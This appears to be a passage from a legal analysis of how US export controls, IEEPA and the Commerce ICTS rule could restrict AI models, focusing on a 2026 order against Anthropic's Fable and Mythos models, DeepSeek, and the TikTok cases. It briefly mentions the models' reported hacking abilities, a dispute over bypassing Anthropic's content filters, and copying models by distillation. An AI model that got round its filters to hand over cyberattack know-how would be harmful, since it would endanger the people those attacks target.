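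Under Section 4817(b)(2), when the Secretary decides how strict a control should be, he must consider the lists of countries to which the United States restricts exports, and the likely uses and users. He must at least require a licence for countries under an embargo. Congress evidently expected controls to vary between, say, Canada and China, but the June letter treated the two alike. Commerce would probably answer that it considered the countries but had no practical way to separate them, since Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

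Section 4817 also has two relevant exceptions. First, the Secretary may not use this power over technology covered by IEEPA's informational materials exemption. The Harvard Law Review essay treats that exemption as a limit on sanctions that the EAR lack. This is right for the regulations in general, but the essay overlooks section 4817(b)(4), where Congress wrote the limit into the provision Lutnick cited. Second, the Secretary may choose not to require a licence when an American company sells a finished product that it makes generally available to customers, along with the associated technology.

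It is also uncertain whether a model is "technology". Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and Lutnick did not say what that was in this case. The EAR's definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates back to at least 1996 and cannot have been written with language models in mind.

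BIS could have taken the more conventional step of publishing an entry in 0Y521, a temporary holding category on the control list, with technical parameters for the models that concerned it. Every developer would then have known which models were controlled. Mayer Brown suggests such an entry as a possible next step.

### The military-intelligence ground

Lutnick also cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The current text, in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and two further groups of countries. It lists organisations including Russia's GRU, the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau, as well as units in Iran and Cuba.

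Paragraph (b) allows BIS to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will be used for military intelligence in those countries or reach one of their military-intelligence organisations, wherever located. The power covers any item subject to the EAR, so BIS did not have to put Fable or Mythos on the control list first.

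The regulation defines a military-intelligence use narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing military equipment in support of one of these organisations. Hacking a foreign power grid with ordinary computers would not obviously qualify, but BIS can rely instead on the risk that the organisation will obtain the item, however it would use the item. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give a factual basis for concern about that risk.

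The scope of the order is much harder to defend. It used a regulation about the intelligence services of a limited set of countries to impose a licence requirement on every foreign person, including a Canadian lawyer and a Japanese hospital. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

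Commerce can argue that if Anthropic cannot tell who its customers are, every foreign account carries some risk of diversion. A GRU officer can open an account under a false name from any country, and the phrase "wherever located" shows that BIS anticipated buyers outside Russia. But the same reasoning would cover any popular American product that a spy might order through a friend. It would also cover Americans' accounts, which a foreign service could borrow just as easily. Under that reading, neither the word "specific" nor the list of countries would limit anything.

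Another part of the regulations, section 744.6, would have suited a narrower order. According to BIS's overview of Part 744, it prohibits certain activities by Americans in support of military-intelligence organisations. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* extended these controls and clarified that they apply even when the item involved is not subject to the EAR. Under that rule, the government might not have had to show that Anthropic had exported anything, and could have argued instead that an American company was helping the GRU. But the rule would not have supported a ban on foreign users in general, and Lutnick did not cite it.

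### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

Both grounds that Lutnick cited require an export, a reexport or a transfer. His letter described two kinds, "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and "release" of them to a foreign national. If a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server and returns text, but the model itself does not move. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might claim to control in this exchange: the model's weights, access to the model, and its answers.

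#### The weights

Export control law applies most clearly to the model weights, because they are the technology itself. But the only foreign nationals with access to the weights are some of Anthropic's employees. Rozenshtein warns that restricting those employees could lock out researchers whom Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards, and that over time it would make it very difficult for American developers to recruit abroad. Lutnick's second letter exempted these employees for Mythos 5 but kept foreign customers cut off from Fable 5. He therefore first lifted part of the order where its legal basis was strongest, and kept a restriction whose basis was much weaker.

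#### Access to the running model

The government's past statements make it harder to argue that remote access is an export. In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing power over the internet is not subject to the EAR. It issued another opinion in 2011 and reaffirmed the 2009 position in 2014. Mayer Brown notes that companies across the industry have relied on the three opinions and that they are still on BIS's website. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS saw no export when a company ran software on an American server and let foreigners use it remotely, as long as they could not download the software and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

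BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the underlying technology to the foreign person. Briefly seeing an item does not necessarily do that, and neither does the mere possibility of access. As the Harvard Law Review essay argues, a Fable user never sees the weights, architecture or source code, so it is "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic has released them.

Commerce can respond that the opinions concerned a different kind of product. A company that rented a server in 2009 got raw computing power and had to bring its own expertise, whereas a Fable customer gets expertise from the model. An agency can also change its interpretation of a regulation. Even so, a private letter to one company is a weak way to abandon a position that BIS has held publicly for 17 years. The House also passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that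 many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce's most technical argument would concern distillation. If a foreign laboratory could copy much of what Fable can do by asking it enough questions, then giving that laboratory access might amount to slowly releasing the model. Anthropic is poorly placed to dismiss this argument because it has complained forcefully that Chinese companies copy models this way.

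The regulations already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer converts it into object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that if object code doesn't count as a release even though source code can be extracted from it, a chat session shouldn't count as one just because distillation is possible.

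The comparison is imperfect because a distiller never needs the original weights and may end up with a competitive product. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions. The risk of it could justify a limit on bulk use, or a licence for customers who behave like distillers, but it does not explain why a student in Lyon would need a licence to ask a single question.

The publication rule makes the access theory even harder to defend. Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes software that a company has disseminated widely. If letting someone use Fable releases the model to that person, then Anthropic had already released it to the general public, and the exclusion might apply. If use does not release the model, there was no export to control. Commerce could reasonably respond that Fable has not been published in the ordinary sense, because it is a service with terms of use and nobody outside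 Anthropic can copy its weights. But that response is difficult to reconcile with the argument that users have received the model. Mythos 5 does not raise this problem because Anthropic had limited it to selected users.

#### The answers

Rozenshtein also considers whether Fable's answers are themselves technology. The EAR cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks can be controlled items. If Fable writes a foreign user detailed instructions for building such a tool, Anthropic has sent that information abroad. The information has clearly been released, because the user can read it on the screen. The old advisory opinions don't change this, since they never protected a provider that delivered controlled technology along with the service.

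This is the government's soundest theory, but it supports a much smaller order. Most answers contain nothing that the EAR control. Mayer Brown notes that the regulations use the word "required" where the statute has "necessary", so the information has to matter to a particular controlled item, and Lutnick named none. The letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models rather than on any category of answer. To justify banning all foreign use because some answers are dangerous, Commerce has to argue that the ban was a precaution, because Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers. The legal question therefore depends partly on the dispute over the bypass. Under this theory, a company with reliable filters would not need a licence.

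A customer with employees in Canada, Legion Legaltech, put the argument that access is not an export to a federal court on June 23.

### Regulating the data centre's chips

In November 2026, BIS restricted remote use without deciding whether it is an export. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips had been renting them in data centres in other countries. This was legal under the 2009 opinion because the chips went to a permitted country and the Chinese customer received only computing power. BIS (2026) announced a rule to close this gap, effective November 19, and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

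Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new section, 744.24, which requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips and servers if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to rate chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, rates at about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them.

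The rule addresses some forms of evasion. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator that installs chips for permitted customers needs a licence to later rent them to a Chinese company above the limit. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, however little of the server's content is American. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

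The rule has a firmer legal basis than the Anthropic letter because a chip is plainly an item, which appears on the control list and is physically shipped. The EAR have long made a licence depend on what the buyer will do with the goods, and BIS has added one more use. BIS does not have to argue that a customer in Shanghai received an export by logging in. It can leave the 2009 opinion in place for the rental itself and attach its condition to the hardware, which is why Wiley describes the rule as narrowing the old position without wholly overturning it. BIS also published the text, so every data-centre operator can read the same threshold.

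The method is limited by what the supplier knows about its customers' customers. A Chinese company could apparently rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. It is also doubtful that the rule covers a chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia, since the chip has not left the country and BIS presents the rule as a measure against data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's assertions in the rule about the legality of past rentals open to challenge.

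BIS deleted the unenforced entry for model weights from the Commerce Control List in the same document that contained its chip rule. The list now has no entry for AI models, even though the government had restricted two of them five months before the deletion.

### The three cases

Export controls do little to restrict American use of DeepSeek's hosted chatbot, because the EAR govern exports and the service comes into the United States. The EAR can apply to what Americans type, since an engineer who pastes controlled chip designs into the app has sent them to a foreign company. The chip controls also limit the hardware DeepSeek can buy, and the November rule limits what it can rent abroad, but neither prevents Americans from using the app.

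The law restricts DeepSeek's published weights even less when an American company runs them in Virginia. The weights came from abroad and anyone can download them, so giving a foreign employee access to a copy reveals nothing secret. The AI Diffusion Rule would not have changed this, since it exempted published weights. The same exclusion protects an American developer that publishes its own model. Once the weights are public, they are no longer a controlled item that BIS can license, whatever the model can do. But if a company retrains published weights and keeps the new weights private, those could count as technology under the ordinary rules.

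An American company's closed model is the only one of the three that export control can restrict directly. The government has a strong case when the developer sends its weights to a foreign data centre or lets a foreign employee work with them in the United States. BIS could attach conditions to sending weights abroad much as it now does with chips, including conditions on whom the foreign data centre may serve. The government has a reasonable case against particular answers that convey controlled know-how, and against knowing support for a foreign military-intelligence service. A general ban on foreign customers using the model remotely, which is what Anthropic received on June 12, has the weakest support in the statute and the regulations.

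## Emergency economic powers

Export controls apply only when there is an export. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is broader because it covers nearly any dealing in property in which a foreigner has a stake, whether that property is entering the country, leaving it or already here. An order under IEEPA could restrict a Chinese chatbot, which export controls barely affect. It could also cut off an American model's foreign customers without officials having to decide whether a prompt and a reply count as an export. But the law has an exemption for information, and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption to block a ban on TikTok.

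### How the law works

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to give presidents a peacetime counterpart to a First World War statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act. Presidents have mainly used it for sanctions. They also used it to keep export controls in force for 17 years after the old export statute expired in 2001 (Del Terzo, 2026, *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*).

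An order under IEEPA involves five steps. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* contains the list of powers and the exemptions.

1. The President finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad.
2. The President declares a national emergency over that threat, reports the reasons to Congress immediately, and reports again at least every six months.
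3. The President chooses from nine verbs: investigate, block (while an investigation is under way), regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent and prohibit.
4. The President applies the verb to something people do with property, such as buying, using, transferring, importing or exporting it. A foreign country or national must have "any interest" in the property, and the person or property must be subject to American jurisdiction.
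5. The President, or the department acting for him, makes sure that the order does not regulate anything the law exempts.

The requirement of a foreign interest is the main limit on what an order can cover. Treasury's sanctions regulations define "interest" very broadly, so a debt, a contract or a licence can qualify. But if an American developer sells a model to American customers and no foreign country or national has an interest in the deal, IEEPA gives the President no power over it.

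The emergency requirement restrains presidents much less. In the tariff litigation of 2025, the Trump administration argued that courts can't review a declaration of emergency. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which in practice takes enough votes to override a veto. Each house is supposed to meet every six months to consider ending the emergency, but appeals courts have held that it continues even if neither house does. Dozens of emergencies remain in effect, including the one President Carter declared in 1979 over the American hostages in Iran.

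A company that violates an order faces a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, before adjustment for inflation. Wilful violations are crimes. The President can also require people to keep records and give sworn reports about transactions the law covers. The government could use this power to find out who is training a model before deciding whether to stop them.

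Two exemptions matter most for AI. The original act denied the President power over postal, telephone "or other personal communication" that involves no transfer of anything of value. In 1988, Congress added the informational materials exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, after the government seized magazines and books from embargoed countries and restricted how Americans could pay for material from Cuba. The exemption now protects the import and export of "information or informational materials" in any format, including publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. Both exemptions bar the President from regulating the protected activity "directly or indirectly".

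The informational materials exemption does not protect some exports, mainly those that the government controls under two sections of the old export statute. Congress repealed both sections in 2018 when it passed ECRA, so lawyers can dispute whether this exclusion now covers exports controlled under ECRA. The exclusion applies only to exports, so it would not help a President who wanted to keep foreign information out.

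### The 2020 app cases

On August 6, 2020, President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and WeChat, a messaging and payments app from Tencent. He relied on the emergency over foreign communications technology that he had declared in May 2019. The Commerce Department then published lists of prohibited transactions, which barred app stores from distributing or updating the apps and American companies from hosting them or carrying their traffic. The orders did not penalize users, but both apps would soon have stopped working in the United States.

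WeChat's users were the first to win in court. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California halted the ban on September 19, the day before it was due to start. The users had argued that the order exceeded IEEPA, but she based her decision on the First Amendment, finding serious questions about whether the ban violated their freedom of speech. WeChat had about 19 million regular users in the United States. Many had no practical substitute, because China blocks Facebook and WhatsApp, often leaving WeChat as the only way to reach family there. One plaintiff ran a mental-health charity that used the app to counsel more than 400 people, most of them elderly or with little English. Chatbot users could usually switch to a rival far more easily.

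The rulings in the TikTok cases were based on IEEPA. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban on September 27, hours before it would have taken effect. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), a separate case brought by TikTok creators, Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked the remaining prohibitions on October 30.

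Beetlestone relied only on the informational materials exemption. She compared TikTok's videos to the films and artworks on the law's list. The government said it was regulating business deals and any effect on videos was incidental. She replied that Congress had rejected this reasoning in 1988 by adding "indirectly" to the exemption. Before then, courts had accepted trade sanctions that hampered the exchange of publications if the sanctions had a commercial purpose. In her view, a ban violated the exemption if it stopped people from exchanging information, whatever the government intended.

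In his full ruling in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* on December 7, Nichols found that TikTok would probably win on both exemptions. He found that it would probably also win on a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, because Commerce had not considered reasonable alternatives. Unlike Beetlestone, he asked what the government was trying to control. He gave the example of an order to close the *New York Times*. If the newspaper had been smuggling drugs with its deliveries, closing it might not count as regulating news, even though the news would stop. Closing it to keep out Russian propaganda would be unlawful, even if officials did so indirectly by banning sales of ink to the newspaper.

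TikTok won under that test because the government stated two aims in its documents, to stop Chinese propaganda from reaching Americans and to stop Americans' data from reaching China. Nichols treated both aims as controls on information, since Commerce had described the data as "text, images, video, and audio". He also rejected the argument that TikTok messages fall outside the personal communications exemption because they are valuable to TikTok. He reasoned that every letter and phone call earns money for a carrier, so the law must mean value that passes between the people communicating.

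President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021, before an appeals court decided whether Nichols or Beetlestone had the better test. In 2024, Congress passed the app law, which applies to TikTok directly and does not depend on IEEPA.

### Whether a model is information

The government did not dispute before Judge Nichols that TikTok videos are information, but it would certainly dispute that an AI model is. The question has to be considered separately for a model's weights and its answers, because the best arguments differ for each.

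#### The weights

The text of the exemption supports covering published model weights. It applies to "any information" in any format, and its list of examples is open-ended. Anyone can copy, study and discuss a file of published weights, and researchers publish weights partly so that others can examine them. Under Treasury's sanctions rules on Iran, software can also qualify as informational material, so the exemption is not limited to things that people read or watch.

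The government would reply that people use model weights to operate a machine. Nobody learns anything by reading billions of numbers, whereas everything on the law's list of exempt materials conveys something to a person. It would add that Congress was reacting to the seizure of books and magazines. If every digital file were exempt, the government could not use IEEPA to stop imports of malicious software, a result Congress is very unlikely to have intended.

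The Justice Department's 2025 rule on bulk personal data already limits the exemption for informational materials to those that are expressive, excluding technical or functional data. Without that limit, a company might claim that a database of Americans' genomes was informational material and sell it to China. The department's concern is sensible, but the words "technical" and "functional" do not appear in the exemption. A judge could accept the limit for a database but hesitate to apply it to model weights that researchers publish to share their work.

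#### The answers

A model's answers look much more like the items on the list. They are essays, pictures, translations and computer code that the user reads or looks at. But they do not exist until the user asks for them, and Treasury has long held that the exemption does not cover material "not fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place.

That limit helped convict Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who sold a program called ChemPlan to customers in Iran. The legal blog post *Court upholds Iranian trade sanctions* (2011) explains that the federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted Treasury's limit as a permissible reading of the law. ChemPlan was a "dynamic" tool that projected demand for chemicals under conditions the customer chose. Customers could enter their own data and receive a tailored report. A chatbot similarly tailors its output to what users enter, on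 far more subjects, so *Amirnazmi* is the government's best precedent.

A company could make two good arguments that the exemption for informational materials covers its chatbot, even though the chatbot's answers do not exist when the customer buys access. First, the exemption lists news wire feeds, and a newspaper that subscribes to one pays for stories nobody has written yet, so Congress evidently did not think that information had to be complete before the customer bought it. Second, the Third Circuit deferred to Treasury's reading of the exemption when it ruled on ChemPlan, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on unclear statutes. The ChemPlan ruling still binds courts in the Third Circuit, but judges elsewhere would have to interpret the exemption themselves. Judge Nichols had already criticised Treasury's regulation in 2020 for overlooking orders that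 target a service to control information.

The exemption for personal communications is a weaker defence. Only one person takes part in a conversation with a model, and the exemption excludes communications that involve a transfer of anything of value, such as a subscriber's payment to the model's provider.

In its complaint challenging the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Legion Legaltech argued that Fable is informational material, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The emerging-technology provision behind that order incorporates the exemption for such material.

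### Executive Order 14110

The Biden administration also used older statutes to govern AI, but it sought information about models rather than bans. Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, combined IEEPA with the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct and survey American industry for national defence. The administration needed both because IEEPA does not cover an American company that trains its own model in the United States.

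The order used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. The order also used IEEPA to learn about foreign developers, by having American cloud companies report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The initial threshold for these reports would again be 10²⁶ operations, along with a minimum size for the computing cluster.

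In January 2024, the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun requiring developers to submit reports. In September, BIS proposed making the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS finalized the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the Diffusion Rule used the same kind of computing threshold to identify powerful models, so the approach briefly remained in use after the revocation.

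### Rules on cloud customers, investment and data

The reports on foreign customers were part of a larger BIS proposal of January 29, 2024. It would have required American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. It would also have let Commerce restrict particular foreign customers, or countries whose users often rented American servers for cyberattacks. BIS took comments until April 29, 2024, but did not issue a final rule before Biden left office. Trump's revocation of Order 14110 removed the instruction on AI training but left in place the 2021 order behind the identity checks.

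The proposal would have covered a gap in the November 2026 chip rule, which probably does not apply to Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. The government would have learned about the customer and, for a large enough model, about the training.

The outbound investment rule restricts certain American investments in companies tied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that develop advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. Biden ordered it under IEEPA in August 2023, and Treasury put it into effect on January 2, 2025. For AI, the investor's duty depends on the model's purpose and how much computing power the company uses to train it.

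| The Chinese company's AI system | What the American investor must do |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Not invest |
| Trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Not invest |
| Made only for, or intended for, military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Not invest |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations and not in a category above | Notify Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal |
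| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots, and not in a category above | Notify Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal |

Congress wrote the outbound investment programme into permanent law on December 18, 2025, in the annual defence authorisation act. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act amends the Defense Production Act and extends the programme to countries such as Russia and Iran. Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations, and its existing rule applies in the meantime. The programme had run on emergency authority for almost a year before Congress acted, which is the sequence defenders of existing law usually hope for. It also raised none of the information problems of the TikTok ban, because buying shares in a company is not an exchange of information.

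The Justice Department's bulk-data rule, in force since April 8, 2025, limits the sale or transfer of Americans' sensitive data to companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The rule applies once the data exceeds a threshold for its type, such as 100 Americans' genomes or 10,000 Americans' health records. Companies may not sell such data to covered buyers, and may give it to covered suppliers, employees or investors only under set security requirements.

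In one of the rule's examples, an American subsidiary of a Chinese company trains a chatbot on Americans' health records, and the chatbot can reproduce those records when asked. If the subsidiary knowingly sells its parent company access to the chatbot, the government treats this as a prohibited sale of the data. The restriction depends on what data the buyer can extract, so the government does not have to decide whether the model itself is a controlled product. This resembles the soundest theory behind the Anthropic order, in which the government controls particular answers instead of the whole service.

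### The tariff ruling

In 2025, President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. At one point the combined rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

The government's case depended on the President's power under IEEPA to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, accepted that the word is broad but found no other federal statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The law's other eight verbs allow a President to block or control dealings with foreigners, but not to raise revenue. IEEPA also applies to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

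The six justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Under this principle, the executive needs clear permission from Congress before it claims an extraordinary power of great economic or political importance. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) describes three groups of three:

- Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied the doctrine. They noted that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years, and that the sums at stake were far larger than in earlier cases.
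- Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought that ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough.
- Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. They read "regulate" to include tariffs, and Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

In the part of his opinion on major questions, Roberts rejected the government's argument that emergency laws deserve a more generous reading, writing that "there is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine." Only three justices joined that part, so it does not bind lower courts.

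### What the ruling means for a ban

A ban is much easier to defend than a tariff, because "prevent" and "prohibit" are among the nine verbs in the law. The majority said the law allows the President, for example, to block imports and prohibit transactions, and mentioned a 2001 order that blocked diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. The President probably could not charge Americans a 10 percent duty on subscriptions to a Chinese chatbot, but the decision does not stop him from prohibiting the subscriptions. Roberts expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

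A challenger could still argue that banning a widely used model is a major question. If a President can use emergency powers to decide which models businesses may run, the few companies whose models are allowed would control much of the economy's software. There is also little precedent for using IEEPA to forbid Americans to run a freely published program on their own computers. But presidents have often prohibited dealings in foreign property, as in the diamonds order and decades of sanctions, so the government has far more precedent here than it had for tariffs.

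The result might depend on which version of the doctrine prevailed. As Del Terzo explains, Gorsuch requires clear permission when the President uses power that belongs to Congress. The President has no power of his own to regulate foreign trade in civilian software, so a ban on an ordinary chatbot would get close scrutiny. A ban on a model with clear military uses might get less, because the Constitution makes the President commander in chief. Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading a statute in context, which makes her vote harder to predict. She might consider it relevant that Congress passed a separate law for TikTok after the IEEPA ban failed.

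The division also suggests that a challenger should argue the informational materials exemption first. The exemption is an express limit in the statute, so a judge can apply it without taking a position on the doctrine. A company that relied on the doctrine alone might persuade only three justices, because the three dissenters would not apply it to foreign affairs and Kagan's group did not need it.

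### The three cases

IEEPA's wording fits DeepSeek's hosted chatbot well, because a Chinese company owns the service and Americans deal with that company whenever they use it. But a ban on app stores and hosting companies would closely resemble the TikTok order. If officials cited the Communist Party's influence on the chatbot's answers, as Representative Moolenaar did in his letter to Commerce, a judge who followed Nichols would probably conclude that they were trying to control information. Citing only the flow of prompts to China might not avoid the problem, since Nichols counted outgoing text as information too. Under Beetlestone's test, the government's reason for the ban would not matter. The government would do better to argue that a chatbot's answers are made to order, like ChemPlan's reports, and so fall outside IEEPA's exemption for informational materials.

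Treasury could also use IEEPA to sanction DeepSeek, freezing its assets in the United States and forbidding Americans to pay it or sell to it. Congress has specifically allowed IEEPA sanctions for economic or industrial espionage in cyberspace, and officials might cite that provision if they could prove that DeepSeek had copied American models by distillation. Whether distillation through customer accounts counts as espionage is debatable. Nichols also ruled that the espionage provision does not override the exemption for information, so sanctions might end Americans' payments to DeepSeek without lawfully ending their access to its answers.

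The bulk-data rule applies to some uses of DeepSeek's chatbot, but not the most common one. Its ban on data sales covers data that the buyer did not collect directly from the people concerned, so it does not apply when an American types his own medical history into the app. If a hospital sent DeepSeek the records of 20,000 patients for analysis, it would be giving bulk health data to a covered supplier and would have to meet the security requirements.

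IEEPA is a much poorer fit for a copy of DeepSeek's weights on a server in Virginia. The government would first have to show that a foreigner has an interest in that copy. Officials could point to the copyright DeepSeek claims in its R1 model, which it published under a licence that keeps its copyright notice but lets anyone use, change and sell the model. That is a weak basis, because DeepSeek receives no payment and cannot revoke the licence. Whether anyone can own a copyright in numbers that a computer produced during training is also unsettled. Even if a court found an interest, the weights were complete before the American company downloaded them, so Treasury's rule excluding unfinished material from IEEPA's exemption for information would not apply. The government would have to persuade the court that weights are not information at all. It would have a better case against a contract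 under which DeepSeek supported or updated the American company's copy for a fee.

For an American company's closed model, IEEPA would have avoided the biggest legal problem with the June order. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so officials would not have needed to call a chat session an export. But they would have needed an emergency that fit the threat. The 2019 emergency concerns foreign technology that Americans buy or use, whereas the worry about Fable was what foreigners might do with American technology. The essay also notes that Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. IEEPA lets the President act through "instructions", which could probably go to one company, but he would have to declare the emergency publicly and explain it to Congress.

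The exemption would then protect exports of information as well as imports. A Canadian lawyer who asked Fable to summarise a contract would receive text from abroad, and the government would again have to rely on Treasury's rule about material that does not yet exist. An order against named foreign intelligence services and the companies that act for them would be easier to defend than the June order's ban on all foreigners, because it would match the foreign threat the President had declared and follow the usual pattern of sanctions. Anthropic would still need a way to recognise those customers, a problem that the abandoned identity checks for cloud companies would have begun to address.

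## The Commerce supply-chain rule and the FCC's Covered List

The President would not need to declare a new emergency to stop Americans from using a Chinese chatbot, because the Commerce Department already runs a programme under IEEPA for threats of that kind. Its information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rule lets it prohibit technology from companies controlled by a foreign adversary, and explicitly covers artificial intelligence. Commerce has used the rule against a Russian antivirus program and Chinese car software. By August 2026, however, the office that runs it had imposed no new restrictions under the second Trump administration. Officials had instead turned to the FCC's Covered List, which keeps new devices off the market but has little effect on software distributed without a device.

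### What the ICTS rule covers

Executive Order 13873 of May 2019 declared the emergency on which the rule depends and gave the Secretary of Commerce power to prohibit transactions. The current procedures, in 15 C.F.R. part 791, took effect in February 2025. The Federal Register's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024) contains the text along with Commerce's replies to the companies that commented on it. Before it can prohibit something, Commerce must establish that:

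1. Somebody has engaged in the "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of technology that processes, stores or communicates data electronically. Software and cloud services count.
2. The person or property is under American jurisdiction, and a foreign country or national has some interest in the property.
3. The transaction was under way or began on or after January 19, 2021.
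4. The technology is integral to one of the categories that the rule lists.
5. A company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over designed, developed, made or supplied the technology. Any company with its headquarters in China qualifies.
6. The transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic harm to infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

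AI comes in at the fourth step. The 2021 version of the rule included AI in a short list of advanced technologies, and the 2024 version includes it among eleven categories of "critical and emerging technologies". A model could also qualify through other entries on the list, including software that connects to the internet, computing services that handle Americans' sensitive personal data, and products integral to sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, such as banking and health care.

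Commerce defined the remaining terms just as broadly. Importation includes "electronic transmission", so a download from a Chinese company's website can count. Dealing in technology includes receiving it or taking a licence to it. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover only financial transactions, but Commerce refused because some antivirus and tax software is free. It also refused to exclude information in the public domain. Published model weights therefore lack the protection under this rule that they have under export controls, although IEEPA's exemption for informational materials still applies.

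Commerce also removed a threshold that had limited some reviews to products with more than a million users or units sold. Law360's *Inside New Commerce Tech Restrictions* (2025) points out that the department no longer has to choose the "least restrictive means" of dealing with a risk. It can order whatever the Secretary considers necessary.

The Commerce rule's main limits are the link to a foreign adversary and the direction of trade. Commerce defines importation as bringing foreign technology into the United States and excludes exports, so it could not have used the rule against foreigners' access to Fable 5. An American developer does not come under the rule merely by employing Chinese nationals, but it can face a review if it develops software with a company that a foreign adversary controls.

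### From referral to final determination

A case against one company goes through the following steps:

1. Another agency refers the matter to Commerce, or Commerce opens a review on its own initiative.
2. Commerce assesses the transaction in writing and gives other agencies 21 days to comment. It does not have to follow their advice.
3. If Commerce still sees an unacceptable risk, it writes an initial determination, which sets out the facts and proposes either a ban or conditions. Other agencies get at least 21 days' notice before Commerce serves it on the company.
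4. The company has 30 days to reply in up to 50 pages. It can dispute the finding or offer to change its product, and Commerce can extend the deadline by up to 30 days.
5. Commerce considers the reply and seeks the other agencies' agreement. It can treat an agency's silence for 14 days as consent, and only an official of at least a deputy secretary's rank can object.
6. Commerce issues a final determination within 180 days of serving the initial one, unless the Secretary decides that he needs longer. The document must be unclassified and must address the company's arguments. If Commerce bans the transaction, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register.

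The waiting periods total 86 days if everyone uses the full time. The Secretary can depart from the steps when following all of them would probably cause "unusual and extraordinary harm" to national security. A company has no right to see the information behind the decision, even if it is unclassified, but it does get written reasons and a chance to reply before a ban begins. BIS runs this procedure and also the one used for the letter that stopped Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, that letter gave no specific details and took effect at once.

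### Kaspersky and connected cars

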